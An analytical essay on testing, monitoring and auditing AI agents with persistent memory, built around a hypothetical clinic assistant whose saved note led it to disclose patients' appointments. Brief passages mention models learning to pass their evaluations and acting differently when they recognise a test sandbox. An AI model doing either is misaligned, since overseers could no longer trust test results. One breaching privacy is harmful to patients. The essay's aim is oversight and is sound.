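Some of the most alarming figures on long-term decline come from a simulation in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), in which task success fell from 87% to 51% when agents drifted. Rath modeled 847 workflows using assumed characteristics of models such as GPT-4 and did not observe deployed agents, so the figures reflect the simulation's assumptions. Simulated systems with explicit long-term memory were more stable, but this result depends on the same assumptions and is weak evidence that memory protects real agents.

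Data from real use are scarce. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) compares agents that kept their memories with agents whose files were wiped before each session. The agent with memory and high autonomy asked questions far more often than the other three (19% against about 5%). But the study had only one agent per combination of settings, so the difference could be due to chance.

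*Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) provides a longer record, of one agent that Alzahrani used for research and teaching over 306 days. The agent's memory grew from 502 files in May to 1,627 in December, far more than the few notes in most experiments. Until late May, its daily notes contained about nine sections per active day with words such as "failure", "risk" or "verification". After that, they contained between two and three. The drop could mean that the agent had fewer problems, that the work had changed, or that the notes had become less thorough. Alzahrani had also lost some of the original logs, and nobody independently assessed the quality or safety of the agent's work. Even a carefully recorded deployment can therefore fail to show whether a test at release predicts later behavior if nobody repeats a fixed set of tests along the way.

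### What a release test can carry forward

| What a customer wants to know | What a test at release can establish | What calls for a new test |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent behaves with an empty memory | The behavior itself | A new model or new instructions |
| How readily the model applies a memory where it doesn't belong | The tendency, if the vendor tests each important behavior with sample memories | A new model |
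| Whether the memory retrieves the wrong material | The risk for a given design, if the sample histories are long enough | A new memory design, or a much longer history |
| Whether the surrounding software adds to the risk | The effect on the platform tested | A new platform or a major update |
| What a particular copy now does | Only its starting point | Important changes to its stored content |

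The test result with an empty memory remains a useful baseline as long as the vendor offers the same model. Tests of safeguards that memory can't influence also stay valid.

The middle rows of the table depend on choices the vendor makes for all its customers, so the vendor can test them once and publish the results. It has to repeat the tests when those choices change, which can happen quickly. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of privacy in commercial AI assistants, had to exclude Meta AI and Perplexity because both dropped their long-term memory features during the study.

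If the clinics' vendor had tested its assistant with sample memories in February, it could have warned both clinics that a saved note might lead to disclosures. But the test would not have shown that only Elm's copy, and not Quay's, would write such a note. To learn that, someone had to examine both copies after they had been in use.

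## Can an agent's changes be described and bounded in advance?

Examining every copy after months of use takes a lot of work, so a vendor would rather decide in advance how far its product may change. Makers of medical devices do this with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Drafting one for the clinics' assistant helps show which of an agent's changes a vendor can describe in advance and which it can only limit.

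### A change plan for the clinics' assistant

Suppose the vendor wants its plan to cover three changes. The vendor will replace the underlying model about twice a year. Clinics will load local drug lists into the assistant's memory, with the names and insurer codes it needs for claims and refill requests. The assistant will also keep writing procedures for itself, as Quay's copy did for the awkward insurer. The columns below are the plan's usual three parts.

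| Change | Description of Modifications | Modification Protocol | Impact Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New model version** | Every copy moves to a named model, with the same tools and permissions | 300 improper requests for appointment details, with an empty memory and again with each of five sample memories; no release if any request succeeds | Better drafts; the new model may apply old notes too widely |
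| **Local drug lists** | A manager uploads up to 2,000 entries with four fixed fields, for use in claims and refill requests only | Software rejects any other text; the vendor tests 20 sample lists, some full of similar names | Fewer rejected claims; one wrong code could affect many patients |
| **Self-written procedures** | Steps for filling in an insurer's form; a procedure may read the claim and the insurance record, and write a draft | Before use, each procedure must correctly fill in 30 past claims that staff have checked; a separate program blocks all other actions | Less work for staff; a procedure could repeat the same error in every claim |

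The model update fits easily because the vendor makes the change itself, everywhere at once, and can test the result before any clinic receives it. The sample memories are the only unusual item, included because each clinic's old notes will still be in place when the new model arrives.

The drug lists fit because the plan states their limits. The vendor can't know which drugs Elm will enter, but it knows that every entry will consist of a name, a strength, a form and a code. It can test the hard cases in advance, such as a list containing both hydralazine and hydroxyzine, which people often confuse. If the list had a free-text field, somebody could write that one doctor's patients may have a drug early, and the assistant might treat this as an instruction. By authorizing changes to the drug lists, the vendor would then have authorized almost any change.

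*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators, supports this approach. It recommends that makers bound the range of each change. For changes that differ between sites, a maker can also describe how it will control each deployment and work with the local institution. In this plan, Elm's manager supplies the list and the vendor's software checks it.

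The entry for self-written procedures describes a kind of change because the vendor could not have listed each procedure in March, when it had never seen that insurer's forms. The vendor can still limit what any procedure may read and do, and require each one to pass a test before the assistant relies on it. It is unclear whether a regulator would accept this entry, since the FDA recommends including only a few specific changes and an assistant could write procedures indefinitely.

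These limits restrict the harm a procedure can do, but they don't make it correct. A procedure that enters the wrong diagnosis code stays within its permissions, and it might pass the test if none of the 30 past claims involved that diagnosis. The plan relies on staff to catch such errors in the drafts. Quay's manager removed that protection when she let the assistant submit claims without review, which would have taken Quay's copy outside the plan.

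Limits on permissions are also more dependable than limits on the type of note. Elm's copy could have saved its lesson as what seemed to be a fact, such as "patients' children usually handle appointments and know the patient's date of birth." A filter that looks for new privacy rules might let this note through. A separate program that checks outgoing messages would work however the assistant had phrased the note.

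The changes can also affect one another. After a model update, the new model will follow procedures that the old one wrote, and it may interpret a vague step differently, so the vendor would have to repeat the 30-claim test for every stored procedure. With ten procedures at each of 1,000 clinics, one update would require filling in 300,000 claims.

### Simulated histories and forecasts

The plan limits what a copy can do, but the vendor can't use it to predict what copies will tend to do within those limits. What happened at Elm might happen at one clinic in ten or one in a thousand. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose to find out through trajectory evaluation, which studies the different ways an agent's behavior can develop as it learns. They write that evaluators would ideally test a system each time it learns something, but this is infeasible for products that learn often and separately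 for each user.

One proposal is for evaluators to build sandboxes in which many copies of an agent work in parallel over many sessions. Evaluators can write the inputs themselves, have simulated users react to each reply, or let a copy choose its own next step. Each copy receives feedback and learns from it as it would in real use. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch off learning, test the copy's abilities and tendencies, and then let it continue.

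The clinics' vendor could simulate 200 clinics for six months each, with receptionists of varying patience. If 14 of the 200 copies of the agent ended up giving appointment times to relatives, the vendor could expect the same at about 7% of real clinics, provided the simulated staff behaved like real ones. It could also look for what the 14 had in common.

The simulated receptionists must be able to correct the assistant. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that many benchmarks give an agent a finished history and then test it with questions about that history. Such a test measures whether the agent can use stored information, but it usually can't show whether the agent learned anything new. If the vendor loaded Elm's September notes into a fresh copy, it could confirm that the notes cause disclosures, but it wouldn't learn how likely the assistant was to write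 them.

Realistic histories are hard to produce. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, citing an argument by Alex Mallen, says that developers may be able to build artificial memories as large as real ones but probably can't reproduce the chains of cause and effect that form over months of use. At Elm, such a chain might begin when a grateful daughter tells other families that the assistant is helpful. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that a system might behave differently if it recognizes the sandbox as a test.

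Evaluators could also use the simulated histories to train a monitor that predicts how a copy will behave after the next session or over a longer period, given its current state and expected inputs. The monitor's probabilities should be calibrated, so that about one in five copies with a forecast risk of 20% goes wrong. In April, such a monitor might have warned the vendor that Elm's copy was likely to start disclosing appointments by summer. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a much more modest example, which predicts a model's behavior only within a single context window.

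Predictions about an agent's next reply already work fairly well. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the memories an agent has retrieved and predicts, before the agent writes anything, whether they will cause a violation. It caught 97% of violations in the simulated medical practice and 98% in the registrar's office. The reported scores imply that only about half of its warnings were correct at the practice and about 40% at the registrar's office. The monitor's training labels also depended on the study's error-prone automated judge. Still, a false warning may do little harm if the agent responds by leaving out the suspicious memory.

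### Obstacles to forecasting

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two obstacles from the study of dynamical systems, which are systems whose next state depends on their present one. In a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny differences grow exponentially. If d₀ is the initial difference between two states, the difference after time t is roughly

d(t) ≈ d₀ × e^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Better measurement helps surprisingly little. If the difference between two copies doubled every week, a vendor that measured their states ten times more precisely would extend its forecasts by only about three weeks.

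The other obstacle is that a system can have several attractors, patterns of behavior it settles into from different starting points. Suppose Elm's copy answers a few relatives, more relatives write, and the staff stop correcting it because nobody complains. Each step makes the next more likely. At a stricter clinic, early corrections could push the same assistant toward refusing everyone. If the vendor simulated only strict clinics, its results could all look safe, and it would miss the pattern at Elm.

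Sensitivity to small differences and the existence of another attractor are both easier to prove than to rule out. One pair of similar copies that diverge can demonstrate sensitivity, and one bad outcome can reveal another attractor. No finite number of simulations with good outcomes can exclude either, and an attacker could deliberately search for the histories that the vendor missed.

Nobody yet knows how much these obstacles affect real agents. The shuffling experiments by Al-Tawaha and colleagues are mildly reassuring, since the order of the messages mattered less than their content. But those experiments replayed fixed messages, so the agent's replies couldn't influence what people wrote next. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect both obstacles to be more likely when an agent's replies can influence later messages.

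Some might object that no general-purpose learning system can avoid these obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that only experiments can settle this, which is a reason to start with today's products. Others might argue that developers already explore possible behavior through fine-tuning and attempts to provoke harmful answers. They agree that the aim is similar, but object that current practice ignores information about how people will use the system, such as the vendor's knowledge that receptionists will be correcting its assistant. Another objection is that users can already build new kinds of agents that nobody tested before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard trajectory evaluation as part of the answer to that problem too.

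Their replies to two other objections are less convincing for an office assistant. They argue that output filters will miss new abilities and tendencies, or detect them too late. That is true of a claims procedure that slowly becomes careless, but not of a breach of a fixed rule, such as the one on appointment details. They also reject running a full set of tests after each step, as in traditional online learning, because a general-purpose system has too many tasks. The clinics' assistant has only a few tasks that could seriously harm a patient, so the vendor could test those often, though the number of copies would be the main difficulty.

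### Drift limits, expiry dates and retest triggers

A vendor that can't forecast a copy's behavior can still decide when a test result is no longer valid. In the January 2026 post for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez suggests that regulators require deployed models to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. A model that exceeded that distance would need a new evaluation. Developers would also report how long each evaluation remains valid and define the events that end its validity early. Another proposal is to build models with a stable part for safety behavior and a changeable part for learning.

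Barez proposed these ideas for models that change their weights, and acknowledges that none is fully developed. They can be adapted to agents with memory, but setting a drift limit first requires defining how to measure drift.

The vendor could easily count changes to the stored text, but the count would be misleading. If Elm's copy has 400 notes, the note about relatives is 0.25% of them, while 300 new notes about pharmacy hours might not affect any important reply.

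Comparing replies is better. For a message x, the vendor can calculate the total variation distance between a copy's replies in its present state z and in its release state z₀:

D(x) = ½ × sum over all replies y of |p(y | z, x) − p(y | z₀, x)|

The distance is 0 if the two versions reply in the same way and 1 if their replies never overlap. Suppose the release discloses an appointment in 1% of trials and Elm's copy does so in 95%. If the vendor sorts replies into disclosures and refusals, the distance is 0.94. If it instead averages the distance over 100 test messages, and the other 99 get the same replies as before, the result is 0.0094, so a limit on the average would let Elm's copy pass.

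The formula also counts improvement as drift. Quay's copy moved a long way from the release when it became more cautious about outgoing messages. A useful limit would therefore count only changes for the worse. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for software that plans a car's movements, shows one way to do this. It scores each update against the starting version and counts the cases that got worse. It also reports the worst stage in a series of updates, so readers can see a dangerous period in the middle even if the final score is good.

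For the clinics, the vendor could choose a few dozen situations that matter to patients and set a maximum decline for each. People would have to make these choices, because no formula can determine whether a faster reply is worth a slightly higher risk of disclosure.

Barez would eventually like to measure drift inside the model by checking whether the mechanisms behind its refusals still exist. Such checks could take little enough computation to run after every update, and might detect a problem before behavior changes. The tools don't exist yet, and for an agent with memory they would also have to check when the mechanisms operate. Elm's copy still has every mechanism it had in March, but the note affects when they operate.

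To set an expiry date for its release test, a vendor needs to estimate how quickly copies change. Suppose that each week 2% of the unchanged copies save something that materially alters their replies. After t weeks, the test still describes a share of 0.98^t of the copies, which is about 90% after five weeks, 59% after 26 weeks and 50% after 34. A vendor that wanted its test to describe at least 90% of copies would have to let the result expire after five weeks. It could estimate the weekly rate from a sandbox or from a sample of real copies.

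A single retest date would be too late for some clinics and too early for others, so triggers are a useful addition. The vendor could retest a copy whenever the assistant saves a note about disclosing information, a manager loosens a permission, or staff begin to overrule the assistant unusually often. The corrections at Elm would have triggered a test before the assistant wrote its note.

Repeated tests can also change the agent. Barez warns that a model that learns from its evaluations may learn to pass them, and *What happens after we solve continual learning?* raises the same concern. Evaluators can keep the tests from changing an agent with memory by testing a read-only snapshot. They would still have to replace the questions periodically, because the vendor's engineers could tune the product to those questions.

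An agent with memory already has stable weights separate from its changeable notes, but the notes can still weaken the vendor's rules, as they did at Elm. The stable part would therefore also need a program outside the model that enforces the most important rules.

### The arithmetic of retesting

How many test messages, or probes, does each copy need? If a copy fails at a true rate p and the probes are independent, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

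upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and it is roughly 3 divided by n.

| Probes per copy, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Runs for 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 400,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 3 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 30 million |

Even 300 perfect replies give limited reassurance. A clinic that receives 50 improper requests a week could still disclose an appointment every two weeks. The bound also applies only to the kinds of message the vendor sampled. Three hundred rewordings of one request are much less informative than 300 different requests, because a copy that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others too.

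A rule that allows no failures would also create a lot of extra work. A copy that fails only once in 1,000 requests has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 probes. If all 10,000 copies failed at that rate, the vendor would have to investigate about 2,600 of them every cycle.

At an assumed price of five cents per run, 3 million runs would cost $150,000, or $15 per copy. Each copy would then cost $60 a year to test quarterly or $780 to test weekly, not counting the cost of investigating failures. A clinic might pay $60 but not $780. The cost rises quickly if copies change faster. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* describes a scenario in which every Fortune 500 company has a model that updates every minute. That is 720,000 updates a day, and running 300 probes for each update would require 216 million runs a day.

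The vendor could save money by giving every copy a short test of 40 probes and reserving longer tests for copies that fail a probe or have risky permissions. A copy that fails 10% of the time has a more than 98% chance of failing at least one of the 40 probes, so the short test would catch copies with serious problems. It wouldn't establish that the others fail less than 1% of the time.

The vendor can also choose which copies to test by risk. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 copies have saved a note about privacy or received broader permissions. The vendor tests all 500, along with 200 chosen at random from the rest, and runs 300 probes on each. This takes 210,000 runs, 93% fewer than testing every copy.

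Suppose 60 copies have a serious problem, 45 of them in the high-risk group. The other 15 are among the 9,500 copies that looked safe, and the random sample has only about a 27% chance of including any of them. With a new sample every quarter, the chance of finding at least one within a year rises to about 72%. Elm's copy would be easy to select because its note is plainly about privacy. A copy that had learned to be careless from a user's harmless-looking habits would probably be among the 15.

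The random sample still helps the vendor see whether it has misjudged which copies are risky. If most failures turned up in supposedly safe copies, the vendor would need a different way to choose which copies to test. If the sample were purely random and all 300 copies in it proved sound, the vendor could also be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all copies were faulty, but it would not know whether the copy at a particular untested clinic was faulty.

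Some tests take little effort because they don't require a correct answer for each case. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* suggests metamorphic testing, which checks that a reply stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. The assistant should treat a request from a patient's son the same way as one from a neighbor, since neither is the patient. Elm's copy would answer the son and refuse the neighbor, so it would fail. A copy that disclosed appointments to everyone would pass, which is one reason to combine this method with ordinary probes.

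### Designs that are easier to bound

A vendor can reduce the need for this testing by restricting how its agent learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend contractive update rules, under which differences between copies shrink over time. They also suggest stopping an agent from accumulating experience beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable, and using an automatic circuit breaker to pause or undo learning when a copy becomes unpredictable.

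Expiring memory can have a contractive effect, meaning that two copies that receive the same messages for long enough become alike again. If every note disappeared after 30 days, Elm's March corrections would have stopped mattering by May, unless the staff had repeated them. This works only if the assistant can't use an old note to write a new one, because otherwise the old information survives under a later date. Staff must also teach the assistant the same things repeatedly. The vendor could exempt useful items such as Quay's claims procedure, but each exemption would need its own limits.

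Narrow retrieval restricts which memories can influence a reply. The assistant might read only notes about the patient in question and rules the manager has approved. It would be much less likely to mix up two diabetic patients, but it couldn't use what it had learned from one family's insurance problem to help another. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found the steepest increase in violations where an agent both searched widely and relied on summaries. They write that these features make memory more useful, but their main experiments measured violations, so it is unclear how much usefulness would be lost with narrow retrieval. A vendor would have to measure the loss by giving the narrow and wide designs the same office work.

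With reviewed writes, a new note has no effect until a person or a program approves it, so the vendor can test the note first. But *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026), which studies robots and other physical agents, observes that a gate can let through no harmful updates simply by accepting nothing, in which case the agent makes no progress. The paper recommends measuring how many useful updates get through as well as how many harmful ones.

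Suppose the clinics' copies propose 1,000 notes, of which 20 are harmful and the rest useful. A reviewer rejects 18 of the harmful notes and 200 of the useful ones. The vendor could advertise that the review stops 90% of harmful notes, but the review also discards about a fifth of the useful ones. To discover this, the vendor would have to test the rejected notes in a sandbox and keep the results away from the assistant so that it doesn't learn from them.

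The review also takes the clinic's time, and its value depends on who does it. Elm's receptionists would probably have approved the note about relatives, since it reflected their own corrections. The manager might have rejected it, but she would first have had to notice it among the notes about pharmacy hours and insurance forms.

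## Who can keep, read and vouch for an agent's history?

Elm's manager could at least have searched for the note, because the clinic controls the memory of its copy of the assistant. The vendor understands the assistant far better than she does but has never seen what it saved at Elm. An investigator has to combine what several parties know, and privacy law limits how long any of them may keep their records.

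### What each party knows about the disclosure

Suppose the regulator asks everyone involved why Elm's copy told the man when his mother's appointment was.

The vendor can tell her which model and instructions the copy was using, what makes the assistant save a note, and how it performed in tests. The vendor stores the clinics' memories on its servers, but its contract lets staff read them only when a clinic asks for help, so nobody there knows about the note. The company that trained the underlying model knows nothing about Elm, but it may be the only one that can explain why the model turned eleven corrections into a rule for every patient.

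The manager can show the regulator the note and six months of messages. She can't establish from these whether the assistant read the note before replying, or would have replied the same way without it. Only a replay could show this, and to run one the regulator depends on the vendor for the model and the log of retrieved notes.

The receptionists know why they overruled the assistant. They recognized many of the relatives and knew which patients relied on them. They never typed that reasoning into a correction, so the assistant learned only that a date of birth was enough. The reply saved the patient's son a phone call if she had asked him to manage her appointments, but it was a serious breach if she was hiding an illness from him. Possibly neither company has a record of her wishes.

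With only part of this evidence, the regulator could easily blame the wrong party. In the vendor's tests, the assistant protected patients' privacy, which suggests that Elm's staff caused the problem. Elm's messages show that it gave out appointment times without the manager's approval, which suggests that the product is defective.

### What the EU's AI Act requires companies to log

The AI Act splits the duty to keep records for high-risk systems between the provider and the deployer (the organization that uses the system). These duties would cover the retailer's applicant-ranking system from December 2, 2027, but probably not the clinics' assistant.

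Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. The article doesn't mention memory, but a log that omits it could hardly serve that purpose. If the retailer's system logged every ranking but none of its notes, nobody could tell from the log why it had begun to mark down applicants with career gaps.

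| Who keeps it | Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Technical documentation | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
| Provider | Automatic logs under its control | Six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it |
| Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | The same |

The description of the release must therefore be kept 20 times as long as the minimum period for keeping logs of what happened afterwards. Because the duty to keep logs covers only those "under its control", the retailer may have none to keep if the vendor hosts everything, and the vendor may have none if the retailer runs the system on its own computers. The company that supplies the underlying model might hold the only exact record of the text the model read, but these articles don't require it to keep that record unless it is also the provider or deployer.

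Six months can be too short for a system with a memory, because the period runs from each event while a note can last for years. Suppose the retailer's system saves its note about career gaps on January 10, 2028, and an applicant whom it ranked low in November complains. The note and the log of her ranking still exist, but since July the retailer may have been free to delete the log of the managers' choices that led to the note. The Act requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so regulators could ask for more than six months. It would be sensible to keep the record of a note's origin for as long as the note, or anything derived from it, can still influence the system.

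Article 73 requires the provider to investigate after a serious incident, which can include a breach of anti-discrimination law. The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. But a system with a memory changes as it runs, and may merge a note that would help explain the incident into a summary the next day. The provider should therefore take a snapshot of the system as soon as it learns of the incident.

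### Why privacy law favors shorter histories

Logs that help an investigator also contain personal information. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to such information whether or not a system is high-risk, so it would cover both clinics if they were in the EU. It requires organizations to collect only the personal data they need and keep it no longer than necessary. People can also ask to see, correct or erase data about themselves.

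*IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (July 2026), a note from France's data protection authority (CNIL) and the country's AI and Digital Council (CIANum), examines how these rules apply to agents. The note is exploratory and creates no new duties. It describes the problem as unresolved and its own proposals as still needing testing.

CNIL and CIANum point out that one product may contain several agents, each with its own memory and perhaps a shared one as well. As information spreads among them, it gets harder to tell what the product has kept, who has changed it and when it will expire. In one example, a user deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with an agent. The agent may continue to use the file's contents, and the user can't easily confirm that they have been deleted from its memories.

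A person who wants to correct or erase data about themselves may not know which agent collected it, where it went or which company to ask. The GDPR still requires an identifiable controller, the organization that decides why and how to use the data. At Elm, the controller would normally be the clinic, with the vendor acting on its behalf. If the vendor also used the clinic's memories to improve its own product, it would probably become a controller for that use.

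The note's recommendations illustrate the conflict between audit and erasure. For every task, CNIL and CIANum want users to be able to identify the personal data involved, the agents and outside services that took part, and what they exchanged and in what order, which they say would help establish responsibility when something goes wrong. They also suggest limiting the size of memories and having their contents expire automatically. But the regulator can't later find out which information an assistant used unless somebody still has it. The note doesn't specify how long to keep the records of each task or how to reconcile the two aims.

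Separating the agent's memory from its log would resolve part of the conflict. The clinic could end the assistant's access to a note after 30 days but keep the note longer as evidence, in a log that only investigators can open. The log would still contain personal data, so the clinic would need a lawful reason to keep it.

The right to erasure has exceptions for data that an organization must keep by law or needs for legal claims. The AI Act's logging duty gives the retailer a legal reason to keep its logs, but the clinics would need a different reason. The Act also lets data protection law override its six-month minimum for keeping logs, so the retailer can't treat that period as settled. According to CNIL and CIANum, the European Commission and the EU's data protection board plan to publish guidelines by the end of 2026 on how the two laws fit together.

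Supporters of long retention can argue that some harms take months to surface, and that patients cannot prove what happened without records. Supporters of erasure can reply that a complete log is dangerous, because the theft of every message Elm's patients had sent could hurt far more people than the assistant did.

A narrower log would meet much of this objection. Suppose Elm's copy has handled 20,000 messages and saved 400 notes. If each note had eleven source messages, as the one about relatives did, the clinic would need to keep at most 4,400 messages to explain all the notes. It could delete the rest sooner, except for messages that led to important actions. But an investigator might then miss an influence that the software failed to link to a note.

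### What can remain after a deletion

Suppose a patient at Quay asks the clinic to erase what its assistant has stored about her. The manager can easily delete her messages and a note that she prefers calls after four o'clock. But the assistant also used her claim and eleven others to work out its procedure for the difficult insurer, and it counted her in a summary of patients with unpaid bills.

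A search for her name may miss both of these. Ding and colleagues warn that when an agent condenses its memories, it can lose exact names and dates but keep using the condensed version. They want agents to guarantee "deletion propagation", meaning that a deletion also applies to anything the agent derived from the original.

Quay would have to decide what to do with each derived item. A step such as "attach the specialist's letter if the patient changed insurers this year" no longer identifies anyone, so privacy law probably allows the clinic to keep it, but a step that names a rare disease might identify the only patient who has it. The clinic could rebuild the procedure from the other eleven claims, but the result might differ from the original and would need its own test.

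Deleting everything derived from a record could also make an agent less safe. Quay's rule about checking with the manager came after a complaint about a misdirected email. If the person who complained had asked for erasure and the software had deleted everything derived from the complaint, the rule would have been deleted too, and Quay's copy might have answered the man in September. The manager's instruction doesn't need to include any information about the person, so the clinic should delete the complaint and keep the rule. Software can't reliably make that choice unless the record shows what each entry is for.

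Thorough deletion requires more record-keeping, because somebody has to know where the information went. Random numbers can link the entries, so the links themselves needn't reveal anything about the patient.

Some vendors already offer mechanisms that could help. Unless, a company that sells customer-service agents, advises buyers to ask whether derived copies expire with the original. Its *What your agent remembers, and for how long* (2026) describes replacing personal identifiers with placeholders before sending text to an outside model. Deleting the underlying value leaves its placeholder pointing to nothing. If an agent's summaries used placeholders in the same way, deleting a patient's name once would remove it from all of them. Unless acknowledges that its software may miss some identifiers. It also keeps database backups on a 35-day cycle, so deleted information could remain there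 for some weeks.

### Ways to keep evidence without exposing it

Companies can make a history checkable without giving every auditor a full copy. Each method suits a different question.

| Method | What an auditor can check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hashed or sealed log | Whether anyone changed or removed an entry afterwards | It can't reveal events that the software never recorded |
| Snapshot held by the customer | What the copy had stored that day, and how it replies in a replay | It leaves out what happened between snapshots |
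| Auditor working on site | The full text of the records, and the staff's explanations | Everyone else has to trust the auditor's account |
| Summary statistics | How common a type of note or action is across many copies | They can't explain what one copy did |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text, as Memorix does for files, and even a small edit changes it. In a hashed log, the software calculates a code f for each entry, then combines it with the codes for all earlier entries in a running code c:

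f(i) = H(entry i, random number i)

c(i) = H(c(i − 1), f(i))

Here H is the hash function and i is the entry number. Suppose Elm's software sends the latest running code to an outside auditor every night. If someone later rewrites entry 212, its code and every running code after it change and no longer match the ones the auditor holds. Elm therefore couldn't secretly remove the note about relatives from its log after the disclosure, even though the auditor wouldn't have read any messages.

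The random number protects patients' privacy. Without it, someone who suspected that an entry contained a particular patient's date of birth could use a computer to try every date in a century, about 36,500 of them, in under a second and see which one produced the right code. When a patient asks for erasure, the clinic deletes the text and its random number but keeps f(i). The auditor can still verify the rest of the log and see that an entry once existed. If the clinic erased 40 entries the day after a complaint, the auditor could see the deletions and ask about them.

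A sealed log is encrypted, and the clinic and an outside body could each hold half of the key so that neither can open the log alone. If each patient's entries had a separate key, the clinic could erase them by destroying that key, which would also make copies in old backups unreadable.

Snapshots are more revealing. The clinic could keep one each month and give the vendor only a code calculated from it, so the regulator could later confirm that the clinic had not swapped it for a more flattering one. But every snapshot contains the patients' information, so the clinic would have to edit each one after an erasure request, and an agent replayed from an edited snapshot might reply differently. The software should calculate a code for each entry as well as for the whole snapshot, so the regulator can tell a lawful erasure from tampering.

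Statistics expose the least, but somebody has to verify them. Suppose the vendor reports that none of its 1,000 clinics has a note that weakens a privacy rule, but 14 do. An auditor who examined 30 randomly chosen copies would have about a 35% chance of finding at least one of the 14. With 200 copies, the chance would be about 96%. The auditor would need permission to read some notes from each copy in the sample. Readers can also identify people from very small totals, such as those for a town with only one clinic.

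### Access for outside assessors in late 2026

AI developers began to give outside assessors much deeper access in the fall of 2026. In October, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). Under the approach to such assessments that METR proposed the same month, a company may redact confidential information, but METR can tell readers that the company did so and whether the findings depend significantly on the missing material.

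METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

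*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier METR review, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and was done before the new terms applied. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. Deeper access later gave METR better evidence but left readers less able to check it. An auditor of Elm's copy would face the same problem, because she could read every patient's messages but publish almost none of them. METR's rule would at least let her disclose how much of her conclusion depended on records that nobody else may see.

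OpenAI announced its own pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The protocols cover a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behavior such as deception. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them during training, testing and internal use. Apollo Research may publicly explain the limits of its access.

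Those limits are contentious. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers employee-level access. Many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but finds it plausible that the pilot satisfies OpenAI's separate commitments under the White House accord.

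Six companies have signed that accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year, as the White House put it in a quote from The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee reviewing their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

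Neither METR's assessments nor the accord, as announced, covers the copies that customers use. METR examined how AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, and the accord's wording concerns the safety of models. Apollo Research's work comes closest, since agents used inside OpenAI may build up their own memories, but it covers OpenAI's internal use. The clinics' vendor has not signed the accord, so an auditor hired under it would have no reason to visit Elm. OpenAI runs its customers' dots on its own servers and could let an auditor examine a sample, but the auditor would then be reading the private affairs of people who had agreed to share them with an assistant, not with an outside investigator.

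The number of copies would be another obstacle. If six assessors each examined one copy per working day, they would finish about 510 in four months, or 5% of a product with 10,000 copies.

Auditors also need a definite claim to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardized claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Cotra is concerned with whether people could lose control of advanced AI, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. The vendor of an office assistant could make much simpler claims, such as that no copy gives appointment details to anyone the patient has not authorized. An auditor could test that by comparing a copy's log with the patients' authorizations.

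In the EU, data protection authorities have the clearest power to read a deployed copy's history. The GDPR lets them demand personal data from both the clinic and the vendor, and inspect their premises and equipment. They could combine records that neither company can see in full, though they would still need the vendor's model to replay a decision. CNIL and CIANum suggest that independent evaluations also cover how agents protect personal data, and that the results be published. They add that this would take dedicated staff and money.
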